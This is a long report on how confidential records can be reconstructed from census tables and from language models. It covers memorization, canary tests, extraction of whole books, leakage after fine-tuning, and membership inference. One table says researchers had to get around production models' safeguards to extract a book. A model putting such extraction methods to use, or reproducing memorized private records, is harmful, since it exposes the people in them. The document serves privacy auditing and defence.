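The attack would also be fairly easy for others to repeat, because the team has published its programs and everything else needed to rebuild all the records from public data. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022) describes a different way to reconstruct records from census statistics, using ordinary consumer computers.

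### From tables to weights

Abowd and colleagues conclude that the format of a release is "immaterial" to its risk. The 34 table sets and the reconstructed file contain almost the same information, but the Bureau's rules treated the tables as safe and would have banned the file. For example, the block tables included a combination of four races that only 7,460 non-Hispanic people nationwide reported, although the microdata rules required at least 10,000.

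Replacing the tables with synthetic microdata, meaning artificial records that reproduce the same totals, wouldn't help either. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* points out that an attacker could add up the artificial records to recover the totals and proceed as before. It concludes that making the statistics less precise is the only defense. This is slightly overstated, since publishing fewer statistics also helps. Without the last two table sets, the attacker would have been certain about 14.3 million fewer people.

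Model weights, like census tables, are computed from confidential records, so an agency can't assume that a file of weights is safe just because it contains no readable names or answers. If an agency has published tables from some records and then releases a model trained on the same records, an attacker can use both. Like each additional table, the model and any later versions trained on those records can narrow the range of what the records might be, but can't widen it.

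It is much less clear how easily an attacker could reconstruct records from a model's weights. A census count is a simple sum, and the attacker knows exactly which people it covers. Weights result from a long calculation that depends on random choices, some of which the attacker may not know.

Researchers have recovered training data from small networks. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025) describes an experiment with a two-layer network trained on 100 small pictures. The final layer had four times as many weights as there were numbers in all the pictures combined. The attackers reconstructed training pictures from all the trained weights and the final layer's starting weights.

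Another method uses the change in a model's weights during training. Each training example shifts the weights in a particular direction, and the method in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) searches for a set of examples whose combined shifts would produce the observed change. An attacker can easily find that change if an agency fine-tunes a public model and releases the result.

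Such attacks can also have many solutions. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) warns that the equations behind some of them may not have a unique answer, which could make the results unreliable. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, infinitely many training sets fit the same weights, and some are arbitrarily far from the real one. One way to construct such sets is to split a training example in two. In the terms used for the census attack, the solution variability would be enormous. The attack on weights also became less accurate as the attacker knew less about what the training data could look like.

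Government records often give an attacker much of this knowledge. The census attack succeeded partly because each person had to be one of 27,972 kinds, and the count of each kind had to be a whole number. Tax and benefit forms also have fixed fields with a limited range of answers, so it might be easier to reconstruct records from a model trained on them than from one trained on photographs or written reports. This is a guess that still needs to be tested on real forms.

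The Bureau could have calculated solution variability before it published the 2010 tables and withheld some of them. It couldn't do the same for a neural network, because the calculation requires every published figure to be a simple sum of records. An agency that wants to know what its model reveals has to attack the model and check what data it can recover.

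## How models memorize training data and how it comes back out

Someone who wants confidential records from a language model usually prompts it and reads the output, which is simpler than calculating the records from its weights. Whether a record comes out depends on how probable the model makes it, and training can make a particular passage far more probable than any ordinary guess.

### The probability of a passage

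A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from all the text before it:

P(passage, given the prompt) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

The probability that a model produces a particular passage in response to a prompt, the text the user supplies, is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens. Most long passages are therefore extremely improbable, even if each token is fairly easy to guess. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a passage of 50 tokens (about 38 words) has a probability of about one in 10¹⁵. At 0.9 per token, the probability is about 0.5 percent. At 0.99, it is about 60 percent, so the model would produce the passage word for word in about six tries out of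 ten.

Each training step on a text raises the probability the model gives to the tokens that came next in it. Most of the improvement comes from patterns that many texts share. For example, a model can learn from thousands of hospital files that a date follows the words "date of birth". It can learn which date follows a particular patient's name only from that patient's file, but enough training steps on the file can make that date probable too.

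Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, loosely define memorization as an unusually high probability for a specific training sequence. They use extraction for something narrower, which is getting the model to reproduce the sequence in its output. The two can be far apart. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

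1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a particular training passage on each try, about 3,000 tries give a 95 percent chance of producing it at least once. At a probability of 10⁻²¹ per try, reaching that 95 percent chance would take 3 × 10²¹ tries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries per second. Even a probability of 10⁻²¹ can be a sign of memorization, though, if the model is less likely to produce comparable text from outside its training data.

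The same paper measured this gap for *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-weight model released by Meta. Using a newer novel by the same author for comparison, it found signs of memorization in 68.5 percent of the book. But only 12.3 percent of the book was in passages that someone could reliably extract word for word within 100,000 tries.

### What makes a model memorize

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of word-for-word training passages from language models, including rare and sensitive content, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Carlini's 2022 study, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that memorization grows with model size, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and prompt length. The growth was log-linear, meaning that each doubling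 of one of these factors added roughly the same amount of memorization. In repeat tests on other models, the result for size held up well, but the result for repetition was less regular.

These causes are hard to separate in a finished model because a passage that appears often may also be simple or famous. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) therefore trained their own models for *Hubble*. They inserted passages into the training text, including made-up biographies, and chose at random how often each one appeared, from never to 256 times. Together, the insertions made up less than 0.1 percent of the text.

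Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the inserted passages less than models trained on 100 billion, even when the passages were repeated the same number of times. Models with 8 billion weights memorized passages after fewer repetitions than models with 1 billion. The finished model had not memorized the passages when they appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it had memorized them more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout training.

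The results for size and timing suggest that fine-tuning increases the risk of memorization, because it trains the model on a small collection last. *Hubble* did not test fine-tuning, so this is an inference, but it fits most of the direct evidence below.

A longer prompt can extract more of what a model has memorized. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested how much of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* they could extract from Llama 3.1 70B in pieces of 50 tokens. They could extract about 12.5 percent of the book when they prompted the model with 50 tokens of its text, and nearly 80 percent when they used 800. For government records, the greatest danger therefore comes from someone who already has part of the file, such as a former employee or a relative.

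Many organizations also attach retrieved documents to each prompt so that the model can answer from them. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) tested how an added document affects extraction, using 50,000 web passages and three models of 7 or 8 billion weights. Putting another document in front of the prompt reduced extraction overall, but mostly in borderline cases. The most strongly memorized passages stayed extractable, and a few others became extractable only with the added document.

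### Planted secrets

A developer can measure how much a model memorizes by planting a secret, called a canary, in the training data and then checking the trained model for it. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), another study by Carlini and colleagues, introduced this method and used it to test Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence.

Suppose the developer adds the sentence "The access code is 482915" to the training data, having picked the six digits at random. Nothing else in the data can help the model predict them. After training, the developer has the model calculate the probability of that sentence with each of the million possible codes and ranks them. The measure of memorization, exposure, is

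exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the true code)

If the true code ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000), or about 20. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 10. Exposure rises by one point each time the rank number halves. A code the model had not memorized would be equally likely to have any rank, so it would reach an exposure of 10 by luck only about once in a thousand tests. The maximum exposure depends on the number of possible codes, so scores for a four-digit code and a nine-digit code are not directly comparable.

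Exposure can reveal memorization that doesn't show up in ordinary use. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses it to detect slight increases in a code's probability, even when the model never produces the code in its answers. Exposure also works outside language, and *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict where people will travel next.

A high exposure doesn't mean that the secret will come out, though. The true code can rank first among a million candidates and still have a tiny probability. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers and checked which ones they could recover. In a random pair of one recovered and one unrecovered item, the recovered item had the higher exposure only about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. An agency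 therefore needs to test both exposure and extraction, since high exposure doesn't show which records a user could get, and a few canaries with low exposure aren't enough to establish that the real records are safe.

### Whole books from released and deployed models

Books are convenient for studying extraction because researchers can check the output against the published text. Cooper and colleagues studied 200 books and 14 models with public weights. They moved through each book in small steps and calculated, at every point, the probability that a model would generate the next 50 tokens. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 percent.

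Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. Given only the first few words of the *Harry Potter* book, the model generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. The copy differed mainly in formatting and spelling, with an occasional missing line.

The researchers also took a random sample of passages from the collection of nearly 200,000 books that the 200 came from, and could extract only about 0.6 percent of them from the same model. An agency that tested a random sample of its records could find a rate that low even if its model reproduces a few people's files in full.

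Companies that offer models as a service add safeguards against this kind of copying. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such services in August and September 2025. They had the access of an ordinary paying customer, who gets text back but no probabilities, and counted only matching passages of at least 100 words. Their best runs recovered these shares of the first *Harry Potter* book:

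| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to get around safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Most attempts on other books recovered 10 percent or less, and the companies have since released newer models. The method still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, three months after the researchers told the companies about it.

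A famous book is also easy for a model to memorize because copies and quotations of it are all over the internet, whereas a tax return may appear in the training data once. The book studies show that a model can hold very long texts and that safeguards around it can fail, but they provide little evidence about how often a single private record would leak.

### Models that fill in blanks

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Luo and colleagues trained one model of each kind with 1.1 billion weights on the same data, then trained both further on emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They also tested LLaDA, a larger diffusion model, after the same further training.

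The models received the 100 tokens that came before each of 3,000 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers in the Enron data. The table shows how many of these addresses and numbers an attacker would have at least a 50% chance of getting exactly right within 10,000 tries.

| Model | Weights | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1.1 billion | 213 | 5 |
| Diffusion, all blanks in one step | 1.1 billion | 0 | 0 |
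| Diffusion, one token per step | 1.1 billion | 16 | 0 |
| LLaDA, all blanks in one step | 8 billion | 9 | 7 |
| LLaDA, one token per step | 8 billion | 179 | 23 |

Using more steps helps the attacker because each correct token makes the next one easier to predict. Diffusion models do better in the comparison at equal size, but it may understate how much they leak, because they were given only the text before the missing item and can also use the text after it. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tests attacks that use this later text, including whether someone who knows a model's reply can recover the private question paired with it in the training data.

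### Fine-tuning on sensitive records

The experiment by Noor and colleagues is close to what an agency might do. They fine-tuned four small models, with 1 or 2 billion weights each, on about 83,000 examples, going through the full set three times. The examples included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, which appeared between 1 and 50 times each. The attacker could only send queries, but knew the text that came before each address or number.

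Repeated items were much easier to recover. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, on separate versions of a dataset that repeated the same 50 items a different number of times. They recovered none of the items when each appeared once, 36 percent when each appeared 5 times, 90 percent at 10 times and 98 percent at 50 times.

The models also differed greatly. In the main experiment, ten repetitions were enough to recover 88 percent of the items from Gemma-2-2B and 64 percent from Llama-3.2-1B, but almost none from Gemma-3-1B. At 50 repetitions, the rate for Gemma-3-1B was 62 percent. An agency therefore can't assume that a number of repetitions that is safe for one model is safe for another.

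Google originally trained the fourth model, VaultGemma, with differential privacy, which limits the effect that any one training example can have. After fine-tuning, the model still leaked 46 percent of the items that appeared 50 times. That protection covered only the original training text, so an agency that fine-tunes such a model has to protect its own records separately.

In government files, ten or more repetitions are common. A benefits office may have years of letters to the same person, each with the same address and case number. Items that appeared only once were much safer in this experiment, but not completely safe. When the attacker made ten varied tries for each item, Gemma-3-1B output about 0.2 percent of the items that appeared once or twice in a few of the runs. These cases are too few to support a general rate, but if the same rate held for a million people, it would affect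 2,000 of them.

Szep and colleagues, however, report in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) that repetition poorly predicted which personal details a model memorized. They looked at details that appeared only in the inputs of the training examples, such as a name in a letter that the model learns to classify. Noor and colleagues trained their models to produce the details as answers, and set the number of repetitions themselves. Either difference could explain the disagreement. The result also means that an agency can't assume a detail is safe just because the model never had to output it during training.

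*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on 10,000 real patient records to help with diagnosis. Given 50 tokens from a record, the models correctly produced the next 30 tokens about 5 percent of the time. They reproduced more than 3,000 pieces of protected health information.

It is hard to estimate the risk to patients from these figures. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) objects that such tests mostly assume an attacker who already has part of the patient's note. They also count any matching text, although much of a medical note is standard wording that reveals nothing about anyone. The paper proposes counting disclosed diagnoses and separating text about a specific patient from standard phrases. *TRAP* (2026) likewise measures memorization of the sensitive detail alone, and one of its tests uses diagnoses that each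 appear in a single training example, which is closer to the situation of most people in a government database.

Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce text from its original training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o reproduced long passages of a published book when given a plot summary, while the unmodified model wrote its own version of the story.

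### Facts without the original wording

Most of these tests look for exact copies, so they can miss a model that reveals a patient's HIV status by paraphrasing the medical file, which harms the patient as much as an exact copy would.

Each biography in *Hubble* gave a person's name, birthplace, university, email address and other details. When a biography had appeared 16 times in the training data of an 8-billion-weight model, attackers who already knew most of the person's details could pick a missing one from a list with nearly 100 percent accuracy. Attackers who knew only the name were much less accurate.

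The researchers also trained models on many differently worded versions of each biography, and attackers could still extract the facts. At high levels of repetition, attackers with only a name did better against the larger of these models than against the one trained on exact copies. A plausible reason is that varied wording ties the fact to the person rather than to one sentence. Government files often repeat facts in different words, for example when a diagnosis appears in a referral letter, a laboratory report and a discharge summary. Rewording the records before training would not remove such facts, and a test that searches only for exact sentences could miss them.

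Models can also reveal links that nobody wrote down. *Hubble* included chats between users with made-up personalities. Given a username, the largest models did little better than chance at choosing the right description of the user from ten. But given a description, one model chose the right username from ten up to 34 percent of the time.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, looked for inexact copies of training data. They studied the question-and-answer data that developers use late in training to teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The developers had published this data, so the researchers could compare it with the models' output. They found almost no copies by comparing the wording, but at least ten times as many with software that scores similarity of meaning. One generated mathematics problem had the same question, solution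 and correct answer as a training example, but the usual wording test missed it because the wrong options were different.

A measure of similarity in meaning suits mathematics problems better than personal records. Two tax returns that differ only in income could score as nearly identical, although only one would disclose the taxpayer's actual income. For records, a reviewer needs to check whether the sensitive value is correct.

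The same researchers found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and doesn't directly train it to copy text, also caused some memorization. The probability the model assigned to some training questions rose from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, and it reproduced some of them exactly.

### What the weights add

A person who can only query a model has to wait for a secret to appear in its output. The experiments with phone numbers and commercial services show that secrets can be extracted this way, but a secret with a probability of one in a billion will probably never appear.

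Someone with the model's weights can calculate the probability of a particular output directly, without waiting for the model to produce it. This matters most when there are few possible answers, as with the fixed fields on government forms. Suppose a field in a veteran's file can hold one of 20 diagnoses. The attacker can calculate the probability of each one after the veteran's name and see which stands out, even if the model would normally refuse to discuss the veteran.

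Anyone who has the weights can also control how the model runs. The near-perfect copy of *Harry Potter* depended on searching for the most probable long continuation, a way of generating text that commercial services generally don't offer. Barbero and colleagues' method required control over hidden formatting that a service normally adds itself, so it doesn't apply directly to closed models.

Some services return probabilities along with the text, which gives their users part of the same advantage. The query-only attackers in *Hubble* had these probabilities. An agency that keeps a model on its own machines can withhold them, though a user who repeats a prompt enough times can still estimate the larger ones by counting how often each answer appears.

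### Whether an attacker can know that an answer is right

In the census attack, anyone could prove from the published tables that only one set of records fitted a block. A model's output comes with no such proof, and the model can produce an invented phone number as fluently as a real one. Cooper and colleagues point out in their study of books that if the true text appears once in a thousand tries, nothing marks which of the thousand answers it is.

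A long, exact match between a model's output and a distinctive document is very strong evidence that the document, or a copy of it, was in the training data, because the model is very unlikely to produce that much identical text by chance. But checking for a match requires the document. The researchers could check because they had the books and the canaries. An outsider who wants a stranger's tax return doesn't have the return to compare, and the agency that could confirm a match has no reason to do so.

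Access to a model's weights helps somewhat in telling whether the model memorized a number, because anyone with the weights can compute the probability it gives to each possible number. If a model gives one nine-digit number a probability of 90 percent after a person's name, and every other number almost none, it has probably memorized that number. The number could still belong to someone else with the same name.

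An attacker can sometimes check a model's answer independently, for example by trying a password or calling a phone number to see whether it reaches the right person. Diagnoses and incomes usually can't be checked this way. An attacker who already has part of a file can test whether the model gets that part right. If it does, its other answers about the file are more believable but still unproven, because Wei and colleagues found that a model may memorize one fact from a document and not another.

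For many purposes, though, an attacker doesn't need proof. A blackmailer or a foreign intelligence service can act on an answer that is probably right, and an employer who believes a false answer can still refuse someone a job.

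## Telling a leak from a good guess

A model might correctly say that a man has lung cancer because it memorized his medical file, or because the user mentioned that he has smoked for fifty years and is losing weight. Only the first is a leak, but the answer is the same in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the model leaked the file. Statisticians have argued about the same problem since the Census Bureau announced its attack on the 2010 Census. Critics objected that anyone could have guessed much of what the attack supposedly revealed.

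### Leaving one person out

Abowd and colleagues judge the census attack by a leave-one-out standard. They compare what an attacker can infer about someone from the published data with what the attacker could have inferred if the agency had removed that person's record before publishing. The agency has breached the person's confidentiality if including the record makes the inference much more accurate. An inference that would have been just as good without the record is ordinary statistical knowledge, even when it is unwelcome.

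The main example is a study that followed volunteers from 1959 to 1972 and linked smoking to lung cancer. Suppose an insurer reads the results and raises premiums for all smokers, including Charlie, who took part in the study. Charlie is worse off, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without him, so it did not breach his confidentiality. If the researchers had released their records and the insurer had found Charlie's diagnosis in them, that would have been a breach.

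The same reasoning applies to the census. In 2020, 96.7 percent of the people in Lincoln County, West Virginia, identified as White alone. Anyone who guesses that a particular resident is White will probably be right, whether or not she answered the census.

Suppose a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident, who is also the only woman there in her early thirties. If the Bureau left one of the White residents out of the tables, a reader would still guess correctly that the missing person was White. If it left out the Asian woman instead, the reader would see nine White residents and guess wrong. An attacker who knows her sex and age can find her in the reconstructed data and learn her race, but only because she answered the census.

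The leave-one-out standard does not cover everything that people might call a disclosure. In the class where every student had traces of cannabis, a table that left out one student would still show traces in all the others, so a reader would make nearly the same guess about the missing student. The traditional definitions treat the full table as a disclosure, but the leave-one-out standard may not. Abowd and colleagues accept that such inferences can do harm, and give the example of figures showing where many married same-sex couples lived in 2010, in states that did not allow them to marry. They see the decision to publish such figures as a policy question separate from confidentiality.

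For a model trained on documents, a fair comparison also requires the agency to remove everything about the patient from the training data. Several documents may repeat the same fact, so removing only one might change very little, and the agency would wrongly conclude that the model was just guessing.

### Putting names on the reconstructed records

To add names to the reconstructed census records, the Bureau's researchers matched them with files that listed each person's name, block, sex and age, but not race or ethnicity. When a person matched a reconstructed record on block, sex and age, they assigned that record's race and ethnicity to the person.

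They ran the attack with two such files. One came from commercial databases the Bureau had bought around the time of the 2010 Census, and represented what an outsider could have obtained then. The other came from the census itself, with race and ethnicity removed. It covered 276 million people and simulated an attacker who knew everyone's address, sex and age as well as the Bureau did.

A putative match is any case where the attacker found a record to assign to a named person. The match is confirmed if the person's original census answers show the same race and ethnicity. The attack's precision is

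precision = confirmed matches / putative matches

With the commercial file, the attack produced 166.1 million putative matches and 68.5 million confirmed ones, a precision of 41.2 percent. The commercial data often disagreed with the census, which caused many of the failures. With the better file, the attack produced 267.8 million putative matches and 208.5 million confirmed ones, a precision of 77.9 percent.

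### The case that the attack was mostly guessing

These totals are less alarming than they sound because most Americans live on blocks where one racial or ethnic group predominates. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, ignored the reconstruction and assumed that every adult had the most common race and ethnicity on their block, which requires only an address and a published table. For 98 percent of people, this guess was right 75 percent of the time on average, and for 11 percent of them it was almost always right. The version of the Bureau's attack that Francis examined had the same 75 percent precision, but it required the attacker to know people's ages and sexes as well.

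Francis made these guesses from a version of the 2010 tables that the Bureau had protected with its new system for 2020. If guessing someone's race this accurately is a breach, the new system fails to prevent it. Francis thinks it isn't a breach, and points out that the Bureau's handbook describes such guesses as a proper use of the data. On that view, the Bureau's attack didn't show a breach either, since its results were no better.

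Ruggles and Van Riper tested how well random guessing would do. As Francis describes their simulation, they created 10,000 imaginary blocks with sizes, ages and sexes drawn at random from national figures. They then drew the ages and sexes again to imitate a reconstruction that used no information about the block. They assumed that race and ethnicity would be right 78 percent of the time, because 78 percent of people share the most common combination of race and ethnicity on their block. On average, 41 percent of records matched on every characteristic, compared with 45 percent for the Bureau's attack.

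In *Escalation of Commitment*, Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024) object to how the Bureau counts matches. Suppose ten non-Hispanic White women aged 22 to 24 live on a block. The attacker can't tell which record belongs to which woman and has to assign them at random, yet the Bureau counts ten confirmed re-identifications. Muralidhar and Ruggles report that only 17.4 percent of people are unique on their block by sex and age group, and conclude that most of the putative matches were random. They argue that the Bureau's own research staff had previously counted only unique records for this reason.

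They also call the confirmation step circular. The reconstructed records have no personal identifier, so the attacker copies one from the file of names, and the Bureau then uses the same identifier to confirm the match. An outsider couldn't confirm a match this way, because doing so requires the confidential census answers. Muralidhar and Ruggles add that nobody has documented a real case of someone being re-identified from the published census tables.

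### People who differ from their neighbors

The critics are right that the national totals don't measure harm. In the example of the ten women, the attacker gets everyone's race right, but could have read it from the block's race table.

The charge of circularity is weaker. The researchers used the identifier to look up a person's census answers, but the reconstructed race and ethnicity still had to match those answers, and the file of names contained neither. The matching was also one-to-one, so each reconstructed record could go to only one person. If nine of the ten women were White and one was Asian, the attacker would have to give the Asian record to one of them. A random choice would be wrong nine times out of ten, and each wrong choice would produce two errors, one for the Asian woman and one for the White woman who received her record.

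Francis wrote that it would help if the Bureau identified cases where the attack revealed much more than the tables were meant to. Abowd and colleagues have since reported results for the people most likely to be such cases. Each person has a race and ethnicity other than the most common one on their block, is the only person there of their sex and age group, and lives on a block whose tables fit only one set of records. About 3.4 million people in the better file meet all three conditions.

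The table compares the attack's precision with that of two methods of guessing. The first is to always guess the most common race and ethnicity on the block. The second is to guess at random in proportion to each group's share of the block's population, which means guessing White 80 percent of the time on a block that is 80 percent White.

| | Everyone, commercial file | Everyone, better file | Vulnerable group, commercial file | Vulnerable group, better file |
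|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction attack | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Guessing the commonest | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Guessing in proportion | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

For the whole population, guessing the most common value is about as accurate as the attack, as the critics said. But this guess is almost always wrong for the vulnerable group, whose members by definition differ from the most common value. The few correct guesses probably occurred because the guesser used the swapped data, where the most common value is sometimes different.

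This also shows the limit of the simulation by Ruggles and Van Riper. It reaches 78 percent accuracy on race by assuming that everyone belongs to the largest group on their block. That assumption would get the race or ethnicity of anyone outside that group wrong.

The study's abstract slightly overstates the result when it says that an attacker can infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million people with 95 percent accuracy. The attacker found a match for 2.42 million of them and was right about 2.30 million, which is 95 percent of the matches but 68 percent of the whole group. Swapping probably protected most of the others by moving their records to another block. Muralidhar and Ruggles say that vulnerable people are still protected because an attacker can only reconstruct the swapped data, but the attacker could still infer the right answer from that data for about two thirds of this group.

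The problem extends beyond these 3.4 million people. On blocks with fewer than 100 residents, the attack's precision was above 50 percent for 23.8 million people outside the most common group, whether or not they were unique. It beat guessing in proportion by at least 32.6 percentage points.

### What the two sides still dispute

An outsider can't confirm a match without knowing some of the true answers. Someone who assigns a race to 100 people in the vulnerable group will be wrong about roughly five, without knowing which five. An outsider's precision could be somewhat lower than 95 percent, because they have to use the reconstructed records to judge who differs from their neighbors, and swapping has put a few of those records in the wrong place. Whether a very likely but unproven inference "identifies" someone's data under Title 13 is a legal question that these experiments can't settle.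 Abowd and colleagues say it does when the inference depends on information unique to that person.

The choice of baseline is also debatable. A real attacker has people's names, and a surname such as Nguyen or Garcia is a good clue to race or ethnicity. Abowd and colleagues consider the comparison fair because neither the attack nor the guesses in the table used names. But guesses that used surnames would probably be right more than 20 percent of the time for many people in the vulnerable group, so the comparison may overstate how much an attacker would gain from the census tables.

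The two sides disagree about how many people are unique. Abowd and colleagues put it at 44 percent, counting people who are unique by sex and exact age, while the critics put it at 17.4 percent, using age groups instead. The first figure is higher because exact ages separate many more people than age groups do. The lower figure is more relevant to this attack, since the reconstruction often got exact ages wrong.

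Household relationships would be harder to guess than race, so a successful attack on them would be stronger evidence of a breach. Abowd and colleagues expect that an attacker could add them to the reconstructed records. Muralidhar and Ruggles reply that the block tables don't break relationships down by sex, age and race together, which means many different reconstructions would probably fit the tables. The Bureau had not published such an attack when Muralidhar and Ruggles wrote.

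One of the critics' arguments supports the Bureau. Muralidhar and Ruggles show that simple subtraction between a few tables can reconstruct sex, age group, race and ethnicity for over 90 percent of the population. They use this to dispute the Bureau's claim that advances in computing created the danger, but it also means an attacker needs no special software. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence of safety, since someone who used the tables this way would have little reason to announce it.

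*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, a 2023 U.S. Census Bureau working paper by Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, concludes that no measure of disclosure risk can meet every reasonable requirement. It finds that comparisons with and without a person's data meet the most requirements, and measures of absolute risk, such as the total number of correct matches, meet the fewest. Several of the authors helped design the attack, but their critics' best argument also counts against absolute measures. Francis's majority guess was effective because the Bureau had publicized a total without saying how much of it guessing could explain.

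### Comparing a passage with similar passages

Applying the leave-one-out standard exactly takes a lot of computation. The Bureau would have had to rerun its tables and the attack without each person in turn, so it compared the attack with simple guesses instead. Retraining a large language model without each document would also take far too much computation. In their work on extractable memorization, Cooper and colleagues propose a substitute they call a matched comparison.

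The researchers take a passage from the training data and collect similar passages that the model never saw, called controls. They then measure how probable the model makes each one, given the text before it. The model can't have memorized the controls, so their probabilities show how well it can predict such text from general knowledge. If *N* is the number of controls, the result for the tested passage is

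*p* = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient letters and holds back 99 similar letters as controls. If no control scores as high as the letter the hospital is testing, *p* = (1 + 0) / (99 + 1) = 0.01. If four controls score at least as high, *p* = (1 + 4) / 100 = 0.05.

The extra 1 in the formula counts the tested letter itself. If the hospital had held back that letter too, it would be one of 100 similar letters, each with the same 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. A hospital that claims memorization only when *p* is 0.01 will therefore be wrong about at most 1 percent of unused letters. If it tests 10,000 unused letters, it would still make up to 100 false claims on average.

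An extreme case shows why a test for memorization needs controls, which are passages that were not in the model's training data. If a user types in a passage and asks a capable model to repeat it, the model will reproduce it perfectly whether or not it was trained on that passage. Cooper and colleagues tested 3,000 passages of each kind and found equal rates of reproduction, so a matched comparison correctly gives no evidence of memorization.

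Short passages cause a less obvious version of the same error. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries it was trained on and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued it word for word.

| Length of continuation | Reproduced from training data | False-positive rate from the controls |
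|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For 10 tokens, the false-positive rate is about 24 percent of the rate for training passages. Ordinary prediction could therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent extractions, although the comparison can't show which ones. For example, a model could complete "She was born in Paris, the capital of" without having seen the sentence. For 50 tokens, the false-positive rate came from a single control, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

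The length of the ending also changes how probable it must be to count as evidence. In one comparison, a 10-token ending needed a probability of 95 percent, while a 50-token ending needed only about 0.0009 percent. Tests on government records therefore call for caution, because the sensitive part is often short. A diagnosis or a year of birth may take only a few tokens, and a model can often guess it.

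In their book tests on Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues paired *The Da Vinci Code* and three other books each with a newer book by the same author. They set each threshold at the highest probability the model gave any 50-token passage in the newer book, after removing quotations from older works. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had very likely seen.

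The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²¹ down to 10⁻²⁷. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 29 percent, the whole passage has a probability of about 10⁻²⁷, the lowest threshold. By this measure, the model had memorized 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

These thresholds are less reliable than the Wikipedia test, because each depends on a single newer book and has no known false-positive rate. If an author's style had become harder to predict, the threshold would be too low. The main result doesn't depend on the exact threshold, though. Making it 100,000 times higher reduced the shares only to 46.4 and 28.4 percent.

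### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference is a different attack, in which someone who already has a record tries to work out whether the developer trained the model on it. This would reveal almost nothing about a person in a census, which is meant to include everyone. But if an agency trains a model only on patients of an HIV clinic or on people under investigation, learning that someone's record was used reveals that they belong to that group.

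In the simplest version, the attacker gives the model the record and guesses that it was in the training data if the model assigns it a very high probability. Since common phrases are probable anyway, some attackers subtract the record's probability under a second, smaller model. In the strongest attacks, the attacker trains many extra models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. This comes close to a true leave-one-out test, but it takes a great deal of computation for large models.

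Carlini, Chien and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that average accuracy is a poor way to judge these attacks. They recommend counting how many training records an attack finds while wrongly flagging at most 0.1 percent of other records. Suppose an attacker checks 100,000 residents of a city against a model trained on 1,000 of them. Even if the attack finds all 1,000, a false-positive rate of 5 percent means it also flags 4,950 people who were never in the data, so most of the people it flags are errors. At a rate of 0.1 percent, it wrongly flags 99.

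Many published attacks on large language models seemed to work well, but in flawed tests. Researchers usually didn't have a random set of records that the developer had left out of training, so they assembled a comparison set afterwards, which often differed from the training data in date or style. One popular test, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members, so an attack could pass by telling old text from new.

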